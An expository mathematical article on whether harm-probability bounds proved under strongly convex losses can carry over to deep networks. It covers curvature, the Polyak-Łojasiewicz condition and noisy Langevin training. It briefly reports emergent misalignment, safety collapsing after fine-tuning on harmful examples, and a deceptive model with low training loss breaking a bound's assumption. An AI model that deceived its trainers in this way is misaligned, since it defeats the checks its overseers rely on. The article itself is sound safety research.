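# Provable harm bounds for neural networks trained with non-convex objectives

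## What a bound on harm states, and what convex training means

A harm bound is a proved upper limit on the probability of a specified harmful event involving a trained AI system. Some harm bounds concern the training process, which adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Avoiding Unsafe Sets When Training with Langevin Dynamics* (Oberman, 2026) bounds the probability that a noisy training run is in a failure region, a set of parameter settings whose behaviour counts as harmful. Most of its results assume that the training loss is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Language models are deep neural networks, and their losses do not have that shape. This raises the question of what such a proof implies for a deep network.

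A theorem that assumes strong convexity guarantees nothing about a network trained with a non-convex objective. But a proof seldom needs its whole premise. This one may use only one or two consequences of strong convexity that a weaker condition could also imply. To find out, we need to know which probability the theorem bounds and how the proof uses strong convexity.

### Three probabilities of harm

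"The probability that the model is harmful" can mean at least three things.

A bound on harm can be a probability over training runs. The parameters usually start at random values and the data arrive in random order, so running the same recipe twice gives two different networks. These differences can matter for safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a small Llama model trained further on one fixed dataset, with fixed settings, ended with a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the random seed. That was the most extreme case, and randomness in the model's answers probably accounts for part of the gap. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task such as writing insecure code starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. Only 2 of 12 open-source models showed the effect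 consistently across seeds.

It can also be a probability over inputs, meaning how often a fixed network receives a prompt that it mishandles.

The bounded quantity can also be a probability over sampled outputs, with both the network and the prompt fixed. A language model picks each word or word fragment at random from a distribution, so one prompt can produce many different answers. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) bound this probability in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* and contrast it with randomness from the choice of prompt.

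The three can differ by orders of magnitude. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. When Olmo-3-7B gave its most predictable answer to each request, it answered one harmfully (0.3%). When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 17.9% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74.0%. A request that got exactly one harmful answer in 10,000 has an estimated risk of 0.01% per answer.

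Suppose a developer calls a network dangerous if any of the 313 requests gets a harmful answer within 10,000 tries, and that nine in ten repeat trainings of Olmo (an invented figure) would produce a dangerous one. The probability of harm is then 90% over training runs, 17.9% over inputs and 0.01% over the answers to a borderline request.

A small probability over training runs does not make the other two small either. Suppose training yields a dangerous network with probability at most $\delta$, and any network not classed as dangerous answers a random query harmfully with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Over $n$ queries, the chance of at least one harmful answer is then at most $\delta + n\varepsilon$. The second term grows with the number of queries, but the first does not, because training happens only once. Angell and colleagues calculate that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million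 risk, produce one harmful output a day on average. Making $\delta$ as small as one in a billion would not prevent this.

### The parts of a harm bound

To read a harm bound one needs the harmful event, the source of randomness, the assumptions and the number.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually explicit definition of its harmful event. The paper proposes training a network, the Predictor, to estimate the probabilities of statements without pursuing goals of its own. The harmful event is that training produces a "dangerous Predictor", one whose deployment behind a guardrail (a filter that withholds risky answers) raises the odds of a named harm by more than a set threshold. This definition excludes deliberate misuse and honest mistakes due to too little data or computation. The paper measures harm by the best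 estimate that the available data support, so the guarantee does not cover hazards that the data do not reveal.

| Bound | Harmful event | Source of randomness | Main assumptions | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oberman | The parameters lie in the failure region at a given time | Starting point and training noise | Smooth, strongly convex loss; harmful settings have clearly higher loss | Exponentially small in the number of parameters, under further conditions and after an initial period |
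| Bengio and colleagues | Training yields a dangerous Predictor | The training run | Dangerous Predictors are rare at each level of loss, and training does not make them much more common | A product of two factors, which they argue is small |
| Nazeri and colleagues | A fixed prompt draws a harmful answer | Sampling of the answer | A classifier or human moderator decides what counts as harmful; nothing about the loss | Computed from the model's own outputs |

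People quote the number in a harm bound, but it means little without the assumptions. Someone who gives the assumptions a 90% chance of holding can conclude only that the probability of harm is below roughly 10%, whether the theorem's number is one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

### Loss, curvature and convexity

Write $w$ for the parameters and $f(w)$ for the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. The gradient $\nabla f(w)$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step the other way,

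$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha \nabla f(w),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. For the one-variable loss $f(w) = w^2$ the gradient is $2w$. Starting from $w = 10$ with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves to 8, then to 6.4, and so on towards the minimum at 0.

The definitions that matter here concern curvature, the rate at which the slope changes.

- A loss is *convex* if its curvature is never negative. Both $w^2$ and $w^4$ are convex. The loss $(w^2-1)^2$ is not: it has two minima, at $-1$ and $1$, and a hump between them where the curvature reaches $-4$.
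- A loss is *strongly convex* if its curvature is at least some fixed $m > 0$ in every direction at every point. For $w^2$ the curvature is 2 everywhere, so $m = 2$. The loss $w^4$ fails the test, because its curvature falls to zero at the bottom.
- A loss is *smooth* if its curvature nowhere exceeds a fixed number $L$ in size. For $w^2$, $L = 2$. The curvature of $w^4$ grows without limit, so no $L$ will do.

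The ratio $\kappa = L/m$ is the condition number, and it limits how fast gradient descent can converge. For $w^2$ it equals 1, the best possible value, and a step size of $1/L = 0.5$ reaches the minimum in one step. The two-variable loss $\frac{1}{2}w_1^2 + 50w_2^2$ has curvature 1 in one direction and 100 in the other. With a step size of $1/L = 0.01$, the first step removes all the error in the steep direction, but each step removes only 1% of the remaining error in the shallow direction, which takes about 460 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting size. The best fixed step size roughly halves that number. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, shows that with this step size the error shrinks by a factor of $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$ per step, which is about 0.98 here.

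Some useful models do have strongly convex losses. Logistic regression, a standard method for sorting emails into spam and not spam, gives each feature of the email one weight and adds up the weighted features. Its ridge-regularized version also penalizes large weights:

$$f(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1+e^{-y_i\, x_i^\top w}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

where $x_i$ holds the features of email $i$, $y_i = \pm 1$ is its label and $\lambda > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is convex but can be almost flat. The penalty adds curvature $\lambda$ in every direction, so $m = \lambda$ is a valid floor. The curvature bounds in *DREAM* (2026), a paper on faster optimization methods, also give a ceiling, and if no feature vector is longer than 1 it comes to $L = \frac{1}{4} + \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the condition number is therefore at most 26. *Large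 Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (2025) has the looser ceiling $1 + \lambda$ and the same conclusion, that the condition number grows like $1/\lambda$ as the penalty weakens. Remove the penalty altogether and, if some choice of weights sorts every training email correctly, the loss has no minimum at all, because scaling those weights up always lowers it further.

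Here a user can write down $m$ and $L$ before training starts. A deep network has no such positive $m$, because swapping two unlike hidden units, along with all their connections, gives a different parameter setting with exactly the same loss, so the minimum cannot be unique. Oberman therefore calls global strong convexity a "basin-local idealization" and treats it as a model of fine-tuning or late training inside one valley of the loss.

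### What strong convexity gives a proof

The most basic gift is a single minimum $w_*$. Strong convexity implies

$$f(w) - f(w_*) \ge \frac{m}{2}\|w - w_*\|^2,$$

so every other point has strictly higher loss. The inequality also turns a loss reading into a location. If $m = 2$ and the loss is within 0.01 of its minimum, the parameters lie within 0.1 of $w_*$. A proof about where training ends up then has one neighbourhood to examine.

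Strong convexity also makes the influence of the starting point die away. Run gradient descent on $w^2$ with a step size of 0.1, once from 10 and once from $-6$. Each step multiplies both values by 0.8, and so also the gap between them:

| Steps | First run | Second run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −6 | 16 |
| 10 | 1.07 | −0.64 | 1.72 |
| 50 | 0.00014 | −0.00009 | 0.00023 |

After 50 steps, nobody could tell in practice which run started where. The same holds for any smooth, strongly convex loss. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states more generally that a gradient step of size $1/L$ is a contraction, which multiplies the distance between any two parameter settings by at most $1 - m/L$. In Oberman's continuous-time model, the influence of the starting point fades like $e^{-mt}$.

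On $(w^2-1)^2$, by contrast, runs that start at 0.1 and $-0.1$ end at 1 and $-1$, so a gap of 0.2 grows to 2 and the starting point determines which minimum a run reaches. Weissmann explains that without convexity one can in general hope only for convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. He also proves that, under mild conditions, gradient descent that comes close enough to an isolated local minimum stays near it, even if the loss is much lower elsewhere. A proof of a harm bound therefore has to track the random starting values, which it could ignore under strong convexity.

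The contraction also stops errors from piling up. Real training never follows the idealized process exactly: it estimates gradients from small batches of data, and computers round numbers. Suppose each step lands up to $e$ away from where the exact step would have landed, and each exact step shrinks gaps by a factor $\rho < 1$. The distance $d_k$ between real and ideal training after $k$ steps then satisfies $d_{k+1} \le \rho d_k + e$. If the two start together, the distance never exceeds

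$$e + \rho e + \rho^2 e + \dots = \frac{e}{1-\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.8$ and $e = 0.01$, the ceiling on accumulated error is 0.05, however many steps training takes. With a step size of $1/L$, the ceiling is $e$ times the condition number, so it is high for a badly conditioned loss but still exists. On a flat stretch, where $\rho = 1$, the errors can add up to 100 after 10,000 steps. The problem is worse near the hump of $(w^2-1)^2$, where one small error can send the run into the other valley. A guarantee meant to hold at every moment of a long training run needs an equivalent limit on accumulated error.

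None of this shows that the single minimum is safe. For example, the loss $f(w) = (w-3)^2$ is as well conditioned as a loss can be, but if every setting with $w > 2$ is harmful, the contraction brings gradient descent with a suitable step size into the failure region from every starting point. Ridge-regularized logistic regression also has a unique minimum, but if it is trained on past loan decisions that discriminated against some group, the resulting model may well discriminate in the same way. Oberman therefore adds safety as a separate premise, assuming that the minimum lies outside the failure region and that every harmful setting has a loss at least a fixed amount above the minimum loss. He notes that the second assumption is "a hypothesis, not a theorem", and a deceptive model that achieves low training loss violates it.

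## Why deep networks lack strong convexity, and which weaker conditions they meet

The interchangeable hidden units of a deep network rule out more than a unique minimum. They usually rule out ordinary convexity too. Take a network with one hidden layer of $k$ units. Unit $j$ combines the input $x$ with its incoming weights $u_j$, applies a fixed non-linear function $\sigma$ and passes on the result with outgoing weight $a_j$, so the output is

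$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,\sigma(u_j^\top x).$$

Swapping two units only reorders this sum, so the loss stays the same.

If the loss were convex, its value at the average of several parameter settings would be at most the average of its values at those settings. Reordering a network's $k$ hidden units doesn't change its loss, so averaging any parameter setting over all $k!$ orderings would give a setting with a loss no higher than the original. But the averaged setting has $k$ identical hidden units, and a single unit can compute anything they can. A convex loss would therefore mean that a network with one hidden unit could do as well as a network with any number of them.

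So the loss is not convex, let alone strongly convex, on any task where a second hidden unit helps. Reordering ten distinct hidden units gives $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ copies of each minimum. The ridge penalty that makes logistic regression strongly convex does not remove these copies, because reordering the units leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged.

### A network with two weights

Two trainable weights in a row are enough to cause trouble. Let the input always be 1, let the network multiply it by $a$ and then by $b$, and let the correct output be 1. The loss and its matrix of second derivatives are

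$$f(a,b)=\tfrac12(ab-1)^2,\qquad \nabla^2 f=\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 2ab-1\\ 2ab-1 & a^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every point on the curve $ab=1$ is a minimum. At $(1,1)$ the curvature is 2 across the curve and 0 along it. The gradient is also zero at the origin, but the curvatures there are $+1$ and $-1$, so the origin is a saddle point, and the loss decreases in two opposite directions from it. Negative curvature also occurs very close to the minima. At $(1.1, 1.1)$, which is 0.14 from $(1,1)$, the curvature in one direction is $-0.21$.

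Weight decay, the usual name for a ridge penalty on a network, removes the flat direction at the minimum. Adding $0.05(a^2+b^2)$ to the loss raises every curvature by 0.1 and leaves only two minima, at $(0.949, 0.949)$ and $(-0.949,-0.949)$, where the curvatures are 0.2 and 1.8. The loss is therefore strongly convex near each minimum. Any path between them has to cross a point where $a$ or $b$ is zero, and the loss there is at least 0.5. The loss at the minima is 0.095, so a barrier of 0.405 separates them.

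No amount of weight decay makes this loss convex everywhere. With a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}(a^2+b^2)$, the curvature at a point $a=b=t$ in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other is $1+\lambda-t^2$, which is negative when $t$ is large enough. For $\lambda=0.1$, it turns negative at a distance of only 0.14 beyond the minimum. Oberman offers strong convexity as a model of late training inside one valley, and this loss is strongly convex near the bottom of its valley. But that region is small, and a proof that relies on it must also show that training noise does not move the parameters out of it.

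### The curvature of real networks

In a network with millions of weights, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) has one eigenvalue per weight. Each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If even one eigenvalue is negative at one parameter setting, the loss is not strongly convex.

In trained networks, most eigenvalues of the Hessian consistently lie near zero, and a few lie far above it. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) attributes this pattern to hidden symmetry. In this account, a slightly modified version of the network has a highly symmetric Hessian with many exactly flat directions, and undoing the modification makes these directions nearly flat.

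Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*. They trained a language model with 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens (words or word fragments), estimated its Hessian after 10%, 50% and 100% of training, and found negative eigenvalues. When they rescaled the Hessian the way the training algorithm Adam rescales gradients, the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a medium batch size and much larger at a big one.

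The positive eigenvalues alone would be a problem for a convergence proof. They shrink gradually to about a millionth of the largest, the smallest size the method could resolve. If the smallest resolved eigenvalue were the true $m$, the condition number would be about a million. Gradient descent with step size $1/L$ would then need about 4.6 million steps to cut the error in the flattest of these directions to a hundredth of its initial value, whereas the whole training run at the medium batch size has about 46,000 steps.

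*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) also finds that the loss is flat in most directions. It computes the full Hessian of a very small GPT trained on a simple letter-shifting task. The largest eigenvalue is about 217, and most of the others are near zero. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters and found "extremely large negative eigenvalues". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the estimate used only ten steps of the numerical method and relied on text from a public dataset, as OpenAI has not released the training data. A model could be at a minimum of its own training loss and still show negative curvature on other text.

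Some of the flatness is provable for deep linear networks, which have no non-linear function between layers. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) shows that if such a network has $d_0$ inputs, $d_L$ outputs and weight matrices of rank $r$, the main part of its Hessian has $(d_L-r)(d_0-r)$ eigenvalues that are exactly zero. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and rank 10, 8,100 eigenvalues are zero and 1,900 are non-zero.

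In *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of three trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in a straight line and plotted benchmark scores, including one for safety, where other studies plot the training loss. In almost every random direction, the scores stayed level for a while and then collapsed. In the worst direction, they collapsed at the smallest step tried. This flat region with sharp edges is little like the bowl shape of a strongly convex function, although it gives some support to the idea that fine-tuning can stay inside one valley. Scores along the direction of a mild fine-tuning run behaved much as they did in a random direction, but fine-tuning for ten steps on harmful examples caused a collapse.

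Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, prove that the loss of a typical network with more parameters than training examples to fit is not convex in any neighbourhood of a perfect fit, under a mild condition on the second derivatives of the network's outputs. Near-zero eigenvalues alone do not rule out convexity near a minimum, because a convex function can have flat directions. But the minima of a convex function form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. The perfect fits of such a network generally form a curved surface, which does not have this property. In the two-weight network, $(2,\frac12)$ and $(\frac12,2)$ are both minima, but the loss halfway between them is 0.16.

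### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition

Gradient descent nevertheless drives these losses down quickly, and a weaker condition explains how it can. A loss $f$ with lowest value $f_*$ satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition with constant $\mu>0$ if at every $w$

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla f(w)\|^2 \ \ge\ \mu\,\bigl(f(w)-f_*\bigr).$$

The condition means that the slope is steep wherever the loss is well above its minimum. Polyak and Łojasiewicz each published it in 1963. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt recount this history in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (2026), a retrospective on their 2016 article, which named the condition.

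Exponential decrease of the loss follows in two lines. If the loss is smooth with constant $L$, one gradient step of size $1/L$ lowers it by at least $\|\nabla f(w)\|^2/2L$. By the PL condition this is at least $\frac{\mu}{L}(f(w)-f_*)$, and therefore after $k$ steps

$$f(w_k)-f_* \ \le\ \Bigl(1-\frac{\mu}{L}\Bigr)^k\bigl(f(w_0)-f_*\bigr).$$

The proof does not use convexity. Strong convexity implies the PL condition with $\mu=m$, but the converse is false, as the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes. Karimi and colleagues give the example $d^2+3\sin^2 d$, where $d$ is the distance of a number $x$ from the interval $[-1,1]$. Every point in the interval is a minimum and the curvature outside it falls to $-4$, yet the PL condition holds with $\mu=1/32$. The guaranteed rate can be slow. Here $L=8$, so each step removes at least $1/256$ of the excess loss, and a hundredfold reduction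 could take nearly 1,200 steps.

Karimi and colleagues also list the weaknesses of the PL condition. The constant $\mu$ can be arbitrarily small, nobody knows a simple general test for the condition, and the sum of two PL losses need not be PL. The condition also cannot hold everywhere for a standard neural network, because it implies that every point with zero gradient is a global minimum, and the network's loss has saddle points.

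The two-weight network without weight decay shows both the failure and what remains. Its gradient satisfies

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla f\|^2=\tfrac12(ab-1)^2(a^2+b^2)=(a^2+b^2)\,f(a,b),$$

so the local value of $\mu$ is $a^2+b^2$. This vanishes at the saddle point at the origin and is at least 2 on the curve of minima. Under gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps, $a^2$ and $b^2$ change at the same rate, so their difference stays constant. A run that starts at $(2,0)$ keeps $a^2-b^2=4$. Along its whole path $\mu$ is therefore at least 4, and the loss falls at least as fast as $e^{-8t}$.

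But where the run ends depends on where it starts. From $(2,0)$ it ends at $(2.06, 0.49)$, and from $(1,0)$ it ends at $(1.27, 0.79)$. The distance between the two runs is 1 at the start and 0.84 at the end, whereas under strong convexity it would have shrunk to zero. Nothing pulls the parameters back along the curve of minima, so small errors in that direction can also add up without limit.

The PL condition does supply one simple harm bound. Gradient descent with infinitesimal steps can travel a total distance of at most

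$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,(f(w_0)-f_*)}{\mu}},$$

because under the PL condition every unit of distance lowers $\sqrt{f-f_*}$ by at least $\sqrt{\mu/2}$. If every harmful setting lies farther than this from a known starting point, training without noise never reaches one. For the run from $(2,0)$ the limit is 0.5, and the run ends 0.49 from where it began. A developer who fine-tunes a safe model could use such a bound in principle, but would need a trustworthy value of $\mu$ around the starting point and a proof that all settings within that distance are safe.

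This argument fails when training includes random noise, because the noise keeps moving the parameters even where the gradient is zero. *Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) notes that the condition is enough for noise-free training but appears incomplete for Langevin dynamics, the model of noisy training that Oberman uses. His bound needs a Poincaré inequality, which is a condition on the distribution that noisy training settles into.

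### Restricted strong convexity

Between strong convexity and the PL condition lie several intermediate ones. The restricted secant inequality requires

$$\langle\nabla f(w),\,w-w_p\rangle\ \ge\ \mu\,\|w-w_p\|^2,$$

where $w_p$ is the minimum nearest to $w$. If the loss is also convex, the condition goes by the name of restricted strong convexity. It demands upward curvature only on the way to the nearest minimum, so it permits many minima, but its convex form cannot hold for the networks that Liu and colleagues describe. The version without convexity can hold near their minima. At the point $(1.1,1.1)$ in the two-weight network, where one curvature is negative, the left side is 2.3 times the squared distance to the nearest minimum.

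For a harm bound, the secant inequality has an advantage over the PL condition because it makes the distance to the nearest minimum shrink throughout noise-free training, at least as fast as $e^{-\mu t}$. A run that starts within 0.1 of the set of minima stays within 0.1 of it, so the run is safe if every setting that close to a minimum is safe. The PL condition alone does not guarantee this. Karimi and colleagues describe a two-dimensional, spiral-shaped loss on which the downhill direction can point away from the solution while the loss still falls exponentially, so a run could move farther from the minima and enter a failure region.

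| | Strong convexity | Restricted secant inequality | PL condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minima | Exactly one | One or many | One or many |
| Loss falls exponentially | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distance to the nearest minimum | Always shrinks | Always shrinks | Can grow for a time |
| Influence of the starting point | Dies away | Can last forever | Can last forever |

Statisticians also use "restricted strong convexity", which requires the loss to curve upward at a minimum rate only in certain directions, such as those that change few weights. A proof that assumes this bounds the parameters only in those directions.

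### Very wide networks

The PL condition refers to $f_*$, which is usually unknown, so nobody can check it at a single point. *Fit without fear* (2021) suggests that researchers made little use of the condition for this reason. But $f_*=0$ for a network large enough to fit its training data perfectly, and Liu and colleagues restate the condition in terms of one matrix.

Write $F(w)$ for the list of the network's outputs on its $n$ training examples and $y$ for the correct outputs. The tangent kernel $K(w)$ is an $n\times n$ matrix whose entry $(i,j)$ measures how far a change of weights that raises the output on example $i$ also raises the output on example $j$. Formally it is the inner product of the two outputs' gradients. For the squared loss $f=\frac12\|F(w)-y\|^2$,

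$$\tfrac12\|\nabla f\|^2=\tfrac12\,(F-y)^\top K\,(F-y)\ \ge\ \lambda_{\min}(K)\,f,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K$. So the PL condition holds with $\mu=\lambda_{\min}(K)$ wherever that eigenvalue is positive, which means that training can adjust the output on each example independently. In the two-weight network, with its single example, $K$ is just the number $a^2+b^2$.

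The condition only needs to hold in a large enough ball around the starting point. Liu and colleagues prove that the ball then contains a perfect fit and that gradient descent converges to one without leaving the ball. Making the network very wide keeps $K$ from deteriorating as the weights move, because each weight then needs to change only slightly for the output to change a lot. The network therefore behaves almost like a linear function of its weights, and $K$ hardly changes from its initial value. Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel regime.

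The width that the proof requires is enormous. For a network with $H$ hidden layers and a linear output layer, Liu and colleagues need a width of order

$$\frac{n}{\mu^{6H+2}\,(\lambda_0-\mu)^2},$$

ignoring logarithms, where $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ at the start. With $\mu=0.1$, the factor $1/\mu^{6H+2}$ alone is $10^{14}$ for two hidden layers and $10^{62}$ for ten. This width is sufficient, not necessary, and narrower networks may well satisfy the condition. But the theorem does not cover any network that anyone has built at that depth.

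Practical networks also generally don't train in this regime. Meterez and colleagues cite several studies in which the weights and the tangent kernel change rapidly as a network learns, which makes the kernel approximation inaccurate at practical widths and learning rates. They also tested a more flexible version of the approximation. At each tenth of training, they replaced their language model with its linear approximation around the current weights, trained the approximation, and measured how long it predicted the true fall in loss to within 10%. The table gives that period as a percentage of the training run. They stopped each test after 10% of the run, so no value can be higher.

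| Batch size | Starting at 10% of training | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 64 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 1,024 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 10.0 |

Early in training, the linear approximation fails almost immediately, but near the end it holds for the full length of the test. Training a linear model with the standard language-model loss is a convex problem, so this is good evidence for treating late training as approximately convex. It is not evidence for strong convexity, because the near-zero eigenvalues remain. The test also compared only losses, and two networks with the same loss can behave differently.

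Pre-training of language models also fails a more basic requirement, that the network have at least as many parameters as outputs to fit. Otherwise, the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel cannot be positive. The model of Meterez and colleagues has 168 million parameters, including its embedding and output layers, and had to predict 3 billion tokens. Its kernel on the full training set is therefore singular, and the constant in the theorem is zero. In fine-tuning, the dataset can be small enough that parameters outnumber outputs. For the intermediate case, Liu and colleagues propose a relaxed condition that requires the PL inequality only while the loss is above some level $\epsilon$. A harm bound based on this condition would have to treat every parameter setting with loss below $\epsilon$ as a possible outcome.

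### Transformers and low-rank fine-tuning

Recent proofs establish PL-type conditions for transformers, the architecture behind language models, in simplified settings and over limited regions.

- *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) proves the inequality in a ball around well-chosen starting points. The result concerns a mean-field limit, which replaces the individual weights by a distribution.
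- *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) reduces a transformer's loss to a function of two numbers. The PL condition holds inside a region that contains exactly one point with zero gradient.
- *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) treats transformers that write out intermediate steps. There the condition holds only in the later phase of training.

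A harm bound based on such a result also requires a proof that training enters the region and stays in it. If the condition holds only late in training, the early phase needs a separate argument, because the parameters could pass through a failure region during that phase.

Low-rank fine-tuning also lacks strong convexity, even though it starts from a good model and changes few parameters. It freezes the original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. This product brings back the two-weight problem. Even if the loss is strongly convex as a function of the full matrix $W_0+BA$, it is not convex as a function of $B$ and $A$. Replacing $B$ by $BM$ and $A$ by $M^{-1}A$, for any invertible matrix $M$, leaves the product unchanged, so the minima form continuous families. Weight decay removes most of this freedom but still allows rotations, because they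 preserve the sum of squares. If the correction has rank two or more, a continuum of equally good minima therefore remains.

However, developers typically start with $B=0$ and a random $A$, which is favourable. With one weight of each kind and a required correction of 1, this is the two-weight network started at $(a_0,0)$. The difference $a^2-b^2$ stays at $a_0^2$, so the PL inequality holds along the whole path with constant $a_0^2$. The guarantee is useless if $a_0$ is tiny. The argument also assumes noise-free training with infinitesimal steps, and extending it to a full transformer would require further proof.

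### Why a low loss does not bound harm

All these conditions concern how fast the loss falls. To see how little that can imply about harm, take two weights and the loss

$$f(w_1,w_2)=\tfrac12(w_1-1)^2,$$

which ignores $w_2$. Call a setting harmful if $w_2>1$, and draw the starting value of $w_2$ from a standard normal distribution. Half the squared gradient equals $f$ exactly, so the PL condition holds everywhere with constant 1. The loss vanishes exponentially fast. Meanwhile $w_2$ never moves, and the probability of harm stays at 15.9% forever. No improvement in the convergence rate can change that.

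Adding a ridge penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ makes the loss strongly convex, and after training time $t$ the second weight has shrunk by the factor $e^{-\lambda t}$. When $\lambda t=1$, a run is harmful only if $w_2$ started above $e\approx2.72$, which has probability 0.33%. This probability goes to zero with more training time, so strong convexity appears to have produced safety.

But suppose that settings with $w_2$ *below* 1 are the harmful ones, say because the second weight controls how readily a model refuses dangerous requests. The probability of harm then starts at 84.1%, and the same penalty raises it to 99.7% by $\lambda t=1$. The loss, its constants and the speed of convergence are the same in both cases. The penalty pulls $w_2$ towards zero in both, so whether it raises or lowers the probability of harm depends only on whether zero is a safe value.

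A real network has many directions in parameter space along which the training loss barely changes. A bound on the loss places almost no limit on how far the parameters move in those directions. To bound harm, a proof that uses the weaker conditions must therefore also establish where the harmful parameter settings lie relative to the minima, and how the starting point or a penalty selects among minima with equal loss. An argument about loss values alone cannot bound harm that does not affect the loss.

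### Where strong convexity does hold

Some ways of training a neural network have a strongly convex loss. The simplest is to freeze every layer except the last. The frozen layers turn each input into a fixed feature vector. Training the last layer with a ridge penalty of strength $\lambda$ is then regularized logistic regression on those vectors. The earlier curvature limits for that method apply, but a language model's feature vectors are usually longer than 1. A vector of 1,024 numbers of typical size 1 has length 32. With $\lambda=0.01$, this raises the limit on the condition number of a yes-or-no classifier from 26 at length 1 to about 25,600.

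A harm bound for training only the last layer takes the frozen layers as given, and those came from ordinary non-convex training. Also, if a harmful request and a harmless one have the same feature vector, any last layer will produce the same output for both. The output layer in Meterez and colleagues' model has about 8.4 million weights, or 5% of the total.

A developer could include the other 95% by training a linear approximation of the whole network around its current weights, again with a ridge penalty. This objective is also strongly convex with $m=\lambda$. The guarantee applies to the linear approximation, and it carries over to the original network only to the extent that the two agree, including on inputs where harm might occur.

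A more surprising exception keeps the network non-linear and changes the variables. In the two-weight network with weight decay, only the product $p=ab$ affects the output. Among all pairs with product $p$, the smallest possible penalty $0.05(a^2+b^2)$ is $0.1|p|$. The training problem therefore becomes

$$\min_p\ \tfrac12(p-1)^2+0.1\,|p|,$$

which is convex and has a single solution at $p=0.9$. The two minima from before both have this product, and the lowest loss is again 0.095.

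Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen proved in 2020 that something similar works for every two-layer ReLU network with weight decay. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so on a fixed training set each unit is on for some examples and off for the rest. Once this on-off pattern is fixed, the unit is linear. Pilanci and Ergen rewrite training as a convex problem with a separate block of weights for every possible pattern. If the network has enough hidden units, the solution can be converted back into a network that minimizes the original training objective.

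The convex problem has limited practical use because the number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of features. For 1,000 examples in general position with 10 features each, there are about $5\times10^{21}$ patterns. The problem is also usually not strongly convex, because it has far more variables than examples, and its penalty is not smooth, because it has kinks like that of $|p|$ at zero. Oberman's assumptions therefore still fail. A bound on noisy gradient descent for the convex problem also would not cover ordinary training, which adjusts the original weights, where the separate valleys and the barriers between them remain.

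## A harm bound for noisy training on a strongly convex loss

Oberman starts with a smooth, strongly convex loss and bounds both the probability that a noisy training run ends in the failure region and the probability that it is there at a given moment during training. The second bound matters because a developer may stop training early or deploy an intermediate version of the model.

### Noisy training and the Gibbs measure

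In Langevin dynamics, the $d$ parameters $w$ follow the gradient downhill while random noise of fixed strength $\sigma$ pushes them equally in all directions:

$$dw=-\nabla f(w)\,dt+\sigma\,dB_t,$$

where $B_t$ is Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random jitter. A computer can approximate this with ordinary gradient steps of a small size $\alpha$, adding Gaussian noise of variance $\alpha\sigma^2$ to each parameter at every step. The noise stands in for the randomness of gradients that come from small batches of data.

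The noise keeps the parameters from ever coming to rest at the minimum $w_*$. What settles down is their probability distribution, which approaches the Gibbs measure. If the minimum loss is zero, its density is

$$p_\infty(w)=\frac1Z\,e^{-2f(w)/\sigma^2},$$

where $Z$ makes the total probability 1. Raising the loss by $\sigma^2/2$ divides the density by $e$. For $f(w)=w^2/2$ and $\sigma^2=2$, the Gibbs measure is the standard normal distribution.

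In high dimensions, a typical draw from the Gibbs measure is far from the minimum. With 100 independent standard normal weights, the distance from the minimum is usually close to $\sqrt{100}=10$, and the chance that it is below 5 is less than one in ten trillion. The density is highest at the minimum, but there is so little volume nearby that nearly all the probability lies in a thin shell at a distance of about 10.

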